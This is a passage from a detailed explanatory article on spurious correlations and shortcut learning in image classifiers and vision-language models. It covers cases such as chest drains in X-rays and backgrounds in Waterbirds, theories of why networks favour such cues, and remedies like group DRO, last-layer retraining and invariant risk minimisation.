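Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the drains in the test images and found them in 80% of the collapsed lung cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain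 and 0.77 for those without. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger and most need a correct diagnosis.

This comparison is weaker than the one with surgical ink because the two groups contain different patients, and a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) that needs a drain may be larger and easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) partly addresses this problem. In two collections of X-rays, networks assigned a higher probability to pneumothorax when a drain was present, even in X-rays labelled as showing no pneumothorax, where the size of the collapse can't explain the difference.

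Newer medical studies have found more hidden failures, but they haven't always traced them to a misleading cue. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that take images and text and fail on particular diagnoses despite good average results. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that developers usually look for such failures by comparing groups listed in patient records, such as men and women. That method misses failures caused by image properties that aren't in the records.

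### Texture, hair and gender

Texture can also mislead a classifier, even though it is part of the object, unlike tags, ink and drains. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software that applies the style of one picture to another to make 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed them to people and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual kind of network for images. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose the texture 77.9% of the time.

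The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave an answer that matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. The network's reliance on texture therefore depended on its training data.

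Researchers now dispute whether ordinary networks depend on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the mixed images also covered the background with the second object's texture, and that this texture often included pieces of that object's outline. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking icons shaped like the objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

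Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time. When they smoothed away the texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers concluded that the network relied mostly on the shapes of parts, such as a wheel or an ear.

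By their own measures, however, the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore depend on texture more than the 80% suggests. The experiments also test different things, since a network may prefer texture when the cues disagree and still perform well without it. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also found that the mixed images separate shape from texture imperfectly.

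The difference between people and networks has persisted, at least on tests with mixed images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) found that current models, including large ones trained on images and text, chose shape less often than people did. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks still favoured texture, while networks trained with the help of language chose shape more often.

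Unlike the grass behind a cow, an elephant's skin texture is part of the animal, and it appears on a cat only in an artificial picture. Relying on texture becomes a problem when the surface is missing or altered, as in a line drawing.

Gender is a clearer case of a spurious feature. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits labelled for hair colour, gender and other attributes. Sagawa and colleagues, who made Waterbirds, trained a network on 162,770 of these portraits to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of them showed blond men, about 6% of all the blond people. The network was 94.8% accurate on average but only 41.1% accurate on blond men, so it classified most of them as dark-haired. It may have relied on hair length or make-up instead of gender itself, because those cues would have been nearly as useful.

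### A search through ImageNet

Researchers found most of these cases one at a time. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful spurious features, which trigger a label even when the object is absent.

For each class, the researchers split a network's score into components that varied from one training photograph to another. They then altered a plain grey picture to make one component as large as possible. For one component of "hummingbird", the result looked like a bird feeder without a bird. One researcher spent about 13 hours examining ten components per class, along with typical training photographs and heat maps. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 233 classes remained.

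Feeders were clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird photographs. Networks had also learned to treat graffiti as a sign of freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as a sign of koalas. Jets of water appeared with both fireboats and fountains but more often with fireboats, so networks mistook many fountains for fireboats.

Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed the findings with real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. Four networks labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as hummingbirds, even when bees were on the feeders and "bee" was one of the available labels. As with the cows on grass, ordinary test images would rarely reveal this error.

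The researchers also built a test set of 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They again used the AUC to measure how well a network's confidence in the label separated these photographs from real examples of the class. Networks trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs scored between 0.63 and 0.88, where 1 would mean that real examples always received higher confidence than the photographs in the test set. Every photograph in the set had already fooled at least two of four networks, so these scores don't show how often networks make such mistakes in everyday use.

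The total of 322 also depends on the search criteria. An earlier search found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but it didn't require the feature to trigger the label by itself.

### What a heat map adds

Researchers could not tell the two horse classifiers apart by accuracy, but they could immediately do so from the heat maps. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that a heat map of a single test image can be enough to expose a cue such as the copyright tag. Researchers can therefore use heat maps to identify suspected cues quickly, then test them by editing the picture.

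A heat map shows where the important pixels are but not which property of them matters. If it highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to disease or to the contrast settings of a particular scanner. Differences in sharpness affect the whole picture, so there may be no single spot to highlight. Someone also has to recognise the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heat maps for all 20 kinds of object but didn't notice the blue borders around aeroplanes until a program had sorted the maps into groups.

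Neuhaus and colleagues report that earlier attempts to find spurious features with such methods had mixed success, and heat maps have also misled researchers about an agent that plays the video game Pong. These methods are not always necessary, since a radiologist discovered the chest drain problem by looking at the network's mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues later found that a simple program could have helped. It grouped the pneumothorax cases by how the network represented them internally, and drains appeared in 84% of the cases in the group with few errors but only 17% of those in the group with many.

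### Huskies, wolves and tanks

The husky classifier is probably the best-known example of a heat map exposing a bad rule, but Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the classifier bad on purpose. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, they chose training pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, so that they could test whether explanations of the classifier's answers would help people notice the problem. The experiment is good evidence about explanations, and it confirms that a classifier can learn to rely on snow when the training pictures contain no counterexamples, but it doesn't measure how often this happens by accident.

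Later accounts often omit that the researchers deliberately chose training images with snow behind the wolves. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite the experiment for a "high performance system" that calls any dog-like animal in the snow a wolf. Lapuschkin and colleagues list it beside their own discovery of the horse tag, without mentioning the deliberate choice.

The tank story is older and has even less evidence to support it. In the usual version, an army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it seems to work perfectly until somebody realises that it has learned to recognise the weather, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones. The story has no reliable source, and it can't be checked because no dataset, network or test result is known.

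## Why does training favour the background over the animal?

Networks tend to learn the background first because it fills more of the picture and can often be recognised with a simpler rule. Once a network can classify most of the training images from the background, little error remains to push it towards learning the animal, and a large network can memorise the few images that don't fit. Researchers disagree about which of these steps contributes most to the failure, and about whether such a network learns to recognise the animal at all.

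Sometimes training favours the background because it predicts the label better than the animal does. Among the 1,000 cows and camels described earlier, shape predicted the label correctly for 92% of the animals and the ground did so for 95%. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that several earlier theories rely on the core feature, here the animal's shape, being an imperfect predictor. They asked why classifiers use the background even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

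### A classifier with two inputs

Suppose each picture consists of just two numbers. The animal feature is always +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The background feature is +3 for grass and −3 for sand, and it has the same sign as the animal feature in 950 of 1,000 pictures. Its numbers are larger because the background takes up more of the picture.

Logistic regression, a much simpler relative of a neural network, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score s. A positive score means "cow". With the label y equal to +1 for cows and −1 for camels, the loss for one picture is

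ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−ys))

Each picture pulls the weights in the direction that would improve its score, with a force of 1/(1 + e^(ys)). The force is close to 1 for a picture the classifier gets badly wrong, ½ when the score is zero, and close to 0 for a picture it confidently gets right.

Training starts with both weights at zero, so every picture pulls with a force of ½. All 1,000 pictures pull the animal weight upwards, with an average pull of 0.5. For the background weight, 950 pictures pull upwards and 50 pull downwards, which gives ½ × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35. A first step of size 1 therefore sets the weights to 0.5 and 1.35. A cow on sand now scores 0.5 − 4.05 = −3.55, and the classifier labels it a camel. The less reliable feature received the larger weight because its values are three times as large.

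The next steps begin to undo this:

| Steps | Animal weight | Background weight | Score of a cow on grass | Score of a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 0.49 | 9.85 | 6.90 |

After the first step, a cow on grass pulls with a force of only 0.01, while a cow on sand pulls with 0.97. Together, the 50 exceptions now pull almost five times as hard as the other 950 pictures and reduce the background weight. After 23 steps, the classifier gets every picture right.

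If training went on forever, it would reach the maximum-margin solution, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap. Let w₁ be the animal weight and w₂ the background weight. The maximum-margin solution is the smallest pair of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every picture a score of at least 1 in the right direction. For cows on grass, this means w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1, and for cows on sand, w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions shows that w₁ must be at least 1, so the smallest solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which ignores the background.

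Nagarajan and colleagues used the same kind of problem to show how much remained unexplained. Their problem has the same four groups as the cow and camel example, but the maximum-margin classifier succeeds on all of them.

### Stopping early

Real training runs for a limited number of steps, and the background's influence shrinks slowly. In the example, the background weight stops falling at about 0.49, so the background's share of the score shrinks only because the animal weight keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The background contributes 18% as much to the score as the animal does after 10,000 steps, and still contributes 11% as much after a million.

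Nagarajan and colleagues proved that linear classifiers show this slow decline on a class of such tasks. The background's share falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and it falls more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger. The remaining weight causes no errors on backgrounds like those in the training set, but after 10,000 steps a background about six times as strong would still make the classifier label a cow as a camel.

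They called this cause a statistical skew and isolated it in neural networks by copying images. They started with a dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with a spurious feature that matched its label and once with one that didn't. They duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no information and didn't change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the enlarged set made more mistakes when the spurious feature changed at test time. This happened with both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

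Longer training improved results on Waterbirds, which partly fits this pattern. But by the end the network had fitted every training image, so too little training doesn't easily explain its remaining mistakes in the worst group.

### Memorising the exceptions

Real pictures contain far more than two numbers, and much of the rest is irrelevant detail that varies between pictures. A classifier can use that detail to recognise individual training pictures.

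If each of the 1,000 pictures also has a private feature, equal to 30 for that picture and zero for all the others, the maximum-margin weights become about 0.23 for the animal and 0.21 for the background. (A thousand irrelevant details of size 1 would have about the same combined effect as the private feature.) A cow on sand from the training set gets −0.41 from the animal and background and +1.41 from its private feature, for the required total of 1. The classifier has no weight for the private details of a new cow on sand, so that cow scores −0.41 and is classified as a camel. More training wouldn't help, because endless training leads to this solution. With equal numbers of matching and mismatching pictures, the background weight would be zero.

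In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result of this kind, also illustrated with cows and camels. Without private details, a linear classifier comes to rely on the animal alone as the amount of data grows without limit. With enough private detail and a strong enough background, it fits all the training pictures but labels every new picture by its background. They concluded that a spurious correlation is harmful when combined with memorisation, because a network that has memorised the exceptions has no training error left to correct.

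Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that larger networks can do worse on unusual groups, perhaps because they can memorise more. An over-parameterised model has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example. On the CelebA hair-colour task, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group, while networks wide enough to fit all the training images misclassified more than 60%. Average error, however, fell as the networks got larger.

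In that comparison, examples from rare groups counted for more in the loss, so that each group had the same total weight. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every network size. Extra capacity can therefore cancel the benefit of reweighting, but a small network doesn't avoid the problem without reweighting.

Sagawa and colleagues explained the result by counting how many examples a model must memorise under each strategy. A model that uses the background must memorise the minority images. In their theory the core feature, here the animal, is noisy, so a model that uses it must memorise some images from every group, which can easily be more. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better than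 small ones. The accompanying theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, a far stronger imbalance than in the simulation.

Nagarajan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without assuming a noisy core feature. They noticed that a classifier needs larger weights to separate many images than to separate a few, and suspected that larger collections contain more difficult images. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the background for the majority and the animal for the small remainder. They called this a geometric skew. Let R be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority images by their core features, divided by the size needed for all the images. The weight w on a spurious feature with values of ±1 then satisfies

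1 − 2√R ≤ w ≤ 1/R − 1

If the minority needs only 4% as much weight as the whole collection, the spurious feature gets a weight of at least 0.6. If the minority needs as much weight as the whole collection, the spurious feature's weight is at most zero. A stronger correlation means a smaller minority and a smaller R, which explains why classifiers depend more on the background when exceptions are rarer.

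### Simple features and large features

The two-feature example assumes that the background has the larger numbers. Experiments confirm that networks favour some features over others that predict the label equally well or better.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to use it. One piece is enough if one class has high values of the feature and the other has low values, but the boundary needs several if the classes alternate along the scale.

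One experiment joined two small images into one, with a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, and a network that saw only the vehicles was 95.4% accurate. Four standard networks trained on both halves relied entirely on the digits. Randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising the vehicles had no effect on their answers.

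In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of the striped features could predict all of them. Networks trained on only the striped features reached 100% accuracy on new examples. Networks trained with the simple feature as well reached only about 95%, and scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance. The preference for simplicity therefore lowered accuracy even without a distribution shift. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined this bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

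Shah and colleagues suggested that the spurious features in real photographs are also the simple ones, but they couldn't test this with their datasets. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing it in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, because even that classifier relies partly on a spurious feature when the feature carries extra information.

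They trained ResNet-18, a standard network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too heavily on the circle, even when the square was the better guide. On Waterbirds pictures, the network also relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or taking out the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong setting. Networks therefore use the background partly because it is large, and the number 3 played the same role in the calculation.

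### How one feature crowds out another

In the calculation, the pull of a cow on grass fell from 0.5 to 0.01 after one step. The picture still clearly showed a cow, but it now contributed almost nothing to the animal weight. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the weights.

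Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined it more precisely. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens between two linked features of unequal strength in a simplified, linearised network. They also demonstrated it with points on a plane that were best separated by a curved boundary. After they moved the points slightly, so that a straight boundary could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard constraints on the network did not change this.

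One illustration is a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network trained on the book can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and both give perfect results on it. Once the network follows the arrows, it learns nothing more from the book, although every page still contains a position and a good move.

"Gradient Starvation" tests the mechanism on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour usually indicates the correct label in training and the wrong one in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy. Adding a penalty for very large scores, which keeps well-classified images from losing their influence on training, gave 68.4%. But a quarter of the dataset's labels are deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted about 85% in training. Much of the failure can therefore be explained more simply by colour being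 the better clue. The settings for each method were also chosen using the test data.

### Where the explanations conflict

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were nearly unbiased, while networks with even one nonlinear layer favoured the more available feature, and deeper networks favoured it more strongly. Yet the two-feature classifier is linear, and it relied on the background at first. The results differ partly because the bias was measured at different points in training and on different data. The theory of Hermann and colleagues doesn't cover a run that stops early, and their artificial data had no details unique to individual examples for a model to memorise.

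Their proof also assumes that examples of the same kind hardly vary. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped that assumption and found that linear networks both learn shortcut features faster and give them more weight at the end of training. For clusters of examples that lie in unrelated directions, at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction has the size

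w = π / (σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. If σ² is 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets a weight of 0.09. If σ² is zero, both get a weight of 1. Real images of the same kind vary a lot, so this result is probably the more relevant one for photographs, although the formula itself applies to linear networks trained with squared error.

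Researchers also disagree about the role of the margin. Shah and colleagues argue that networks fail because they don't reach the largest margin, which would require using the simple and complex features together. Sagawa and colleagues argue that the maximum-margin solution is itself the problem, because it memorises the minority examples. Both can be right, since Shah's account describes data with several perfectly predictive features, while Sagawa's describes data with a noisy core feature and plenty of detail unique to each example. Lim and colleagues add that shortcuts can still dominate when training limits the margin, so a preference for large margins can't be the whole cause.

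Nagarajan and colleagues concluded that no single mechanism explains these failures, even in the simplest tasks. The evidence supports this conclusion, because the two-feature classifier fails early for one reason and, when it has private features, fails permanently for another.

### When networks abandon a shortcut

The calculation suggests that a network will stop relying on the background only if the training set contains exceptions, the network can't easily memorise them, and training lasts long enough. Ordinary test scores add no further pressure against using the background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on new data from the same source.

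Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, tried to predict when the switch happens. Their theory depends on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every step. If a shortcut needs larger weights than a rule based on the core feature, weight decay should slowly push the network from one to the other, after a delay of about

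T ∝ (1/ηλ) × ln(V₁/V₂)

Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and V₁ and V₂ are the sums of the squared weights for the shortcut and for the better rule. Weak weight decay should leave the shortcut in place, moderate decay should remove it after a delay, and strong decay should prevent any learning.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders that indicated the class. Accuracy on photographs without borders was 78.2% when the border was right in 50% of the training images, 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95% and 10.2% at 100%. The last figure is about what guessing among ten classes would give, so a network that never saw a wrong border in training learned nothing useful about the objects.

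The evidence for the timing is much weaker. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay, but the delays on CIFAR-10 didn't follow that rule. In the main experiment, networks with weak decay did best on photographs without borders, at 58% to 69%, compared with 55% to 58% for moderate decay. Moderate decay did better in a smaller set of runs with ResNet-18. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every setting. Truong and Truong attribute this to backgrounds and birds being too entangled in the network for the theory to apply. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the shortcut needs larger or smaller weights than the alternative, which the whole argument depends on.

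### Animals that the network encodes but barely uses

A network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of internal features, and its last layer weighs these to choose a label. A network that mislabels a cow on a beach might have no feature for cows, or it might have one but give it too little weight.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. Sagawa and colleagues passed the Waterbirds pictures through a pretrained network, which they kept fixed, and trained only a classifier on top of it. With 90 random combinations of the network's features, the best classifier misclassified 26.6% of the images in the worst group. With enough combinations to fit all the training images, the error was at least 42.4%. Both classifiers drew on the same underlying features, so the larger one had the information about the birds but used it poorly. But the network had not learned those features from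 Waterbirds, so the result doesn't show what a network trained only on those pictures would encode.

The Colored MNIST experiment supports the same conclusion. Pezeshki and colleagues tested their trained networks on coloured images with the digits removed. The networks trained with and without the penalty on large scores were both 9.4% accurate, far below chance, so both had learned the misleading colours. With the digits restored, accuracy was 23.9% without the penalty and 67.2% with it. The network trained with the penalty had kept the spurious feature but still did well, because it gave shape enough weight to override colour.

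Lim and colleagues separated the output of small trained networks into components, ordered by how quickly the networks learned them. On Waterbirds, the fastest components responded to the background, and on CelebA they responded more to the background or the edges of the face than to the hair. The paper's theory for linear networks implies that components learned more slowly also end up with less influence, even when they contain the core feature.

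Other results suggest that networks sometimes don't learn the core feature at all. In the theorem by Shah and colleagues, the weights on the complex feature hardly move from their random starting values. Their experiment with digits and vehicles is less decisive. The network's answers didn't change when the vehicles did, but this could be either because it has no feature for vehicles or because its last layer ignores one. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on data with two equally predictive features mainly represented one, usually the one that was easier to read out from the untrained network.

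Networks pretrained on a broad collection of photographs therefore seem more likely to encode the animal than networks trained only on the biased pictures. This matters for last-layer retraining, a remedy that changes only how the network weighs its existing features, because it can't add information about the animal if the network never encoded it.

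## Do larger datasets or special training methods remove the dependence?

Larger datasets weaken the dependence on backgrounds and other spurious features. Special training methods can nearly remove the dependence on a feature the developer already suspects, but neither approach has solved the problem for features nobody has identified. On Waterbirds, the best methods raise worst-group accuracy from about 74% to 90–94%, but they need extra information, such as background labels or rough outlines of some of the birds.

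### Learning from captions on the web

Most of the networks described so far learned from labelled collections such as ImageNet. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions, a collection so large that it surely includes some cows on beaches. CLIP has no fixed list of labels. It classifies a picture by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a cow" and picking the closest match, so it can attempt a new task without further training.

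In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested CLIP models for this dependence using CounterAnimal, a set of wildlife photographs from the iNaturalist app. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the set as covering 45 animals, each in typical surroundings and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. The models did well on the typical pictures and significantly worse on the unusual ones.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) report in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* that SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type, correctly classified 92.0% of the animals in common surroundings and 82.4% in rare ones. A much smaller network trained on ImageNet scored 87.3% and 71.6%, a gap of about 16 points compared with about 10 for SigLIP2.

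Backgrounds explain only part of that gap. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, SigLIP2 still did 7.9 points worse on the rare set, so the animals in that set may be harder to recognise. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that reliance on backgrounds can't account for all of the CounterAnimal gap. It adds that CounterAnimal was built to challenge CLIP models, so the gap doesn't show how often they fail in general.

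Sometimes the web contains the same spurious correlation as the smaller dataset. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied the watermark on ImageNet's pictures of cartons, which usually names a carton factory or its contact person in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every ImageNet test picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while three versions of CLIP lost only 4 to 5 points. But with the watermark, CLIP recognised six to eight more of the 50 carton pictures, a gain of 12 to 16 points. LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, also contains cartons with watermarks.

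*From What to How* (2025) found that larger versions of CLIP coped better with spurious features than smaller ones, in a test that included features Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet. CLIP was also more robust to these features than linear classifiers, but it did worse when a picture contained misleading text or a label was ambiguous, such as "crane".

More data of the same kind also helps, by more than average accuracy shows. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random subsets of Waterbirds. As the subsets shrank, worst-group accuracy dropped substantially while average accuracy stayed high. A random tenth of the training set would contain only about five or six of its 56 images of waterbirds on land.

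Large pretrained models have mixed results on the standard tests. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports that CLIP was 31.5% accurate on the worst Waterbirds group. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found a much milder problem, with CLIP recognising 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. The wording of the labels can change these scores a lot, which may explain the difference. Qwen3-VL, a newer model that can follow written instructions, reached 70.6% in the worst group when Roder and Schweighofer told it to ignore the background, and did much worse without that instruction.

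The failure on Spawrious, the dataset of generated dog pictures, has largely disappeared. SigLIP2 classified 95.3% of the dogs correctly without training on the dataset, while a small network trained on it classified 37.9% correctly. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that large web collections contain many pictures of dogs, with no strong link between breed and these backgrounds.

### SpuriVerse

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations in vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Nobody can list every correlation in such a model's training data, so the researchers started with the model's mistakes and worked backwards.

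GPT-4o, then a leading model, answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing tests and got 11,225 wrong. The researchers asked it which of these mistakes a spurious feature could explain, and it picked 1,717. People reviewed those and kept 194. For each one, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same right answer. If an umbrella had misled the model about the weather, for example, all the new scenes would be sunny but only half would include an umbrella. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

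They then tested 15 models on the 124 original pictures, the 1,240 generated pictures with the misleading feature, and 1,240 ordinary questions from the same sources.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
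| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model scored above 37.9% on the original pictures, which is worse than guessing. But the researchers had chosen those pictures because GPT-4o got them wrong, and other models tend to give the same wrong answers. The generated pictures are a fairer test, especially for o3 and o4-mini, which were not used to choose them. Both models still scored 31 to 35 points lower on the generated pictures than on ordinary questions. The two sets had different questions, so the misleading feature may not explain the whole gap.

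When the researchers told GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering, its score on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. A prompt that asked it to reason step by step but didn't mention such features raised the score only to 25.0%.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, helped more. Yang and colleagues trained two models on generated pictures for most of the 124 correlations and tested them on correlations left out of the training set. Llama's score on original pictures rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, and a small Qwen model's rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. On ordinary questions, Llama's score fell from 73.4% to 56.8% and Qwen's from 81.2% to 67.2%. Adding ordinary questions to the training set recovered about half of this loss but reduced the gain on original pictures.

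Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of looking past the dominant cue. But the most tempting answer was wrong in every training question, so the models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious option. That would also help with new correlations and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

SpuriVerse tested models several generations older than those in use at the end of 2026, so its scores may not reflect how current models perform.

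### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average in ordinary training with a maximum. If L₁ to L₄ are the average losses in the four groups and θ stands for the network's parameters, the method looks for the θ that makes the largest of them as small as possible:

minimise over θ: max { L₁(θ), L₂(θ), L₃(θ), L₄(θ) }

Ordinary training minimizes average error, so for the 1,000 cows and camels it favors the ground rule, which has an average error of 5%, over the shape rule, which has 8%. Group DRO minimizes the error on the worst group, so it favors the shape rule, whose worst-group error is 8% compared with 100% for the ground rule.

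Sagawa and colleagues' version gives each group a weight q. At every step it multiplies each weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's loss and η sets the speed, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The network then takes a training step on the weighted loss. Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, η is 1 and error rates stand in for losses. If the network follows the ground rule, one update raises the weights of the two groups it gets wrong to 0.37 each and lowers the other two to 0.13 each. The two groups it gets wrong contain 5% of the images but now have 73% of the total weight.

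Once a large network has memorised every training image, the loss is close to zero in every group, which leaves group DRO little to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with a stronger penalty on large parameters, or stopped training early. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training image, so somebody has to know that the background matters and label it in all 4,795 Waterbirds training images.

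### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), needs fewer of these labels. Developers first train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer on a smaller dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

The two-input classifier from the previous section shows why balance helps. The average pull on its background weight at the start was 1.35. With equal groups, that pull is ½ × 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, so the background weight stays at zero while the animal weight still grows.

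Retraining only the last layer works only if the frozen layers encode the animal. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested this condition with a related method that retrains the last layer on edited pictures. On a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second misleading cue, retraining the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet gave 95.7% accuracy in the worst group, and retraining the whole network gave 98.2%. Alavi also trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four artificial cues added to the pictures. Retraining its last layer gave only 19.0% in the worst group, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. The first network had apparently learned what a bird looks like but given it too little weight, while the second had never properly learned to recognise cats and dogs.

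### Looking for links that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation is the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues invented their cows and camels. It requires training data from several environments, such as different countries, and looks for features whose link to the label is the same in all of them. Ideally, the network would find internal features Φ such that a single classifier w on top of them is the best possible one in every environment at once. That is hard to compute, so the practical version adds a penalty:

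minimise over Φ: Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × Dₑ² ]

The sum is over environments e. Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dₑ is the slope, at w = 1, of that loss when all of the network's scores are multiplied by a number w. If Dₑ is zero, the network is neither overconfident nor underconfident in that environment.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 pictures come from a country where the ground matches the animal 99% of the time, and half from one where it matches 91% of the time. The ground still matches the animal in 95% of all the pictures. If a classifier uses the ground and assigns 95% confidence to its answers, that confidence is too low in the first country and too high in the second, with slopes of −0.118 and +0.118. The shape indicates the correct animal 92% of the time in both countries, so a classifier that uses shape with 92% confidence has a slope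 of zero in each.

| | Loss, summed over both countries | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 0.397 | 0.028 |
| Shape | 0.558 | 0 |

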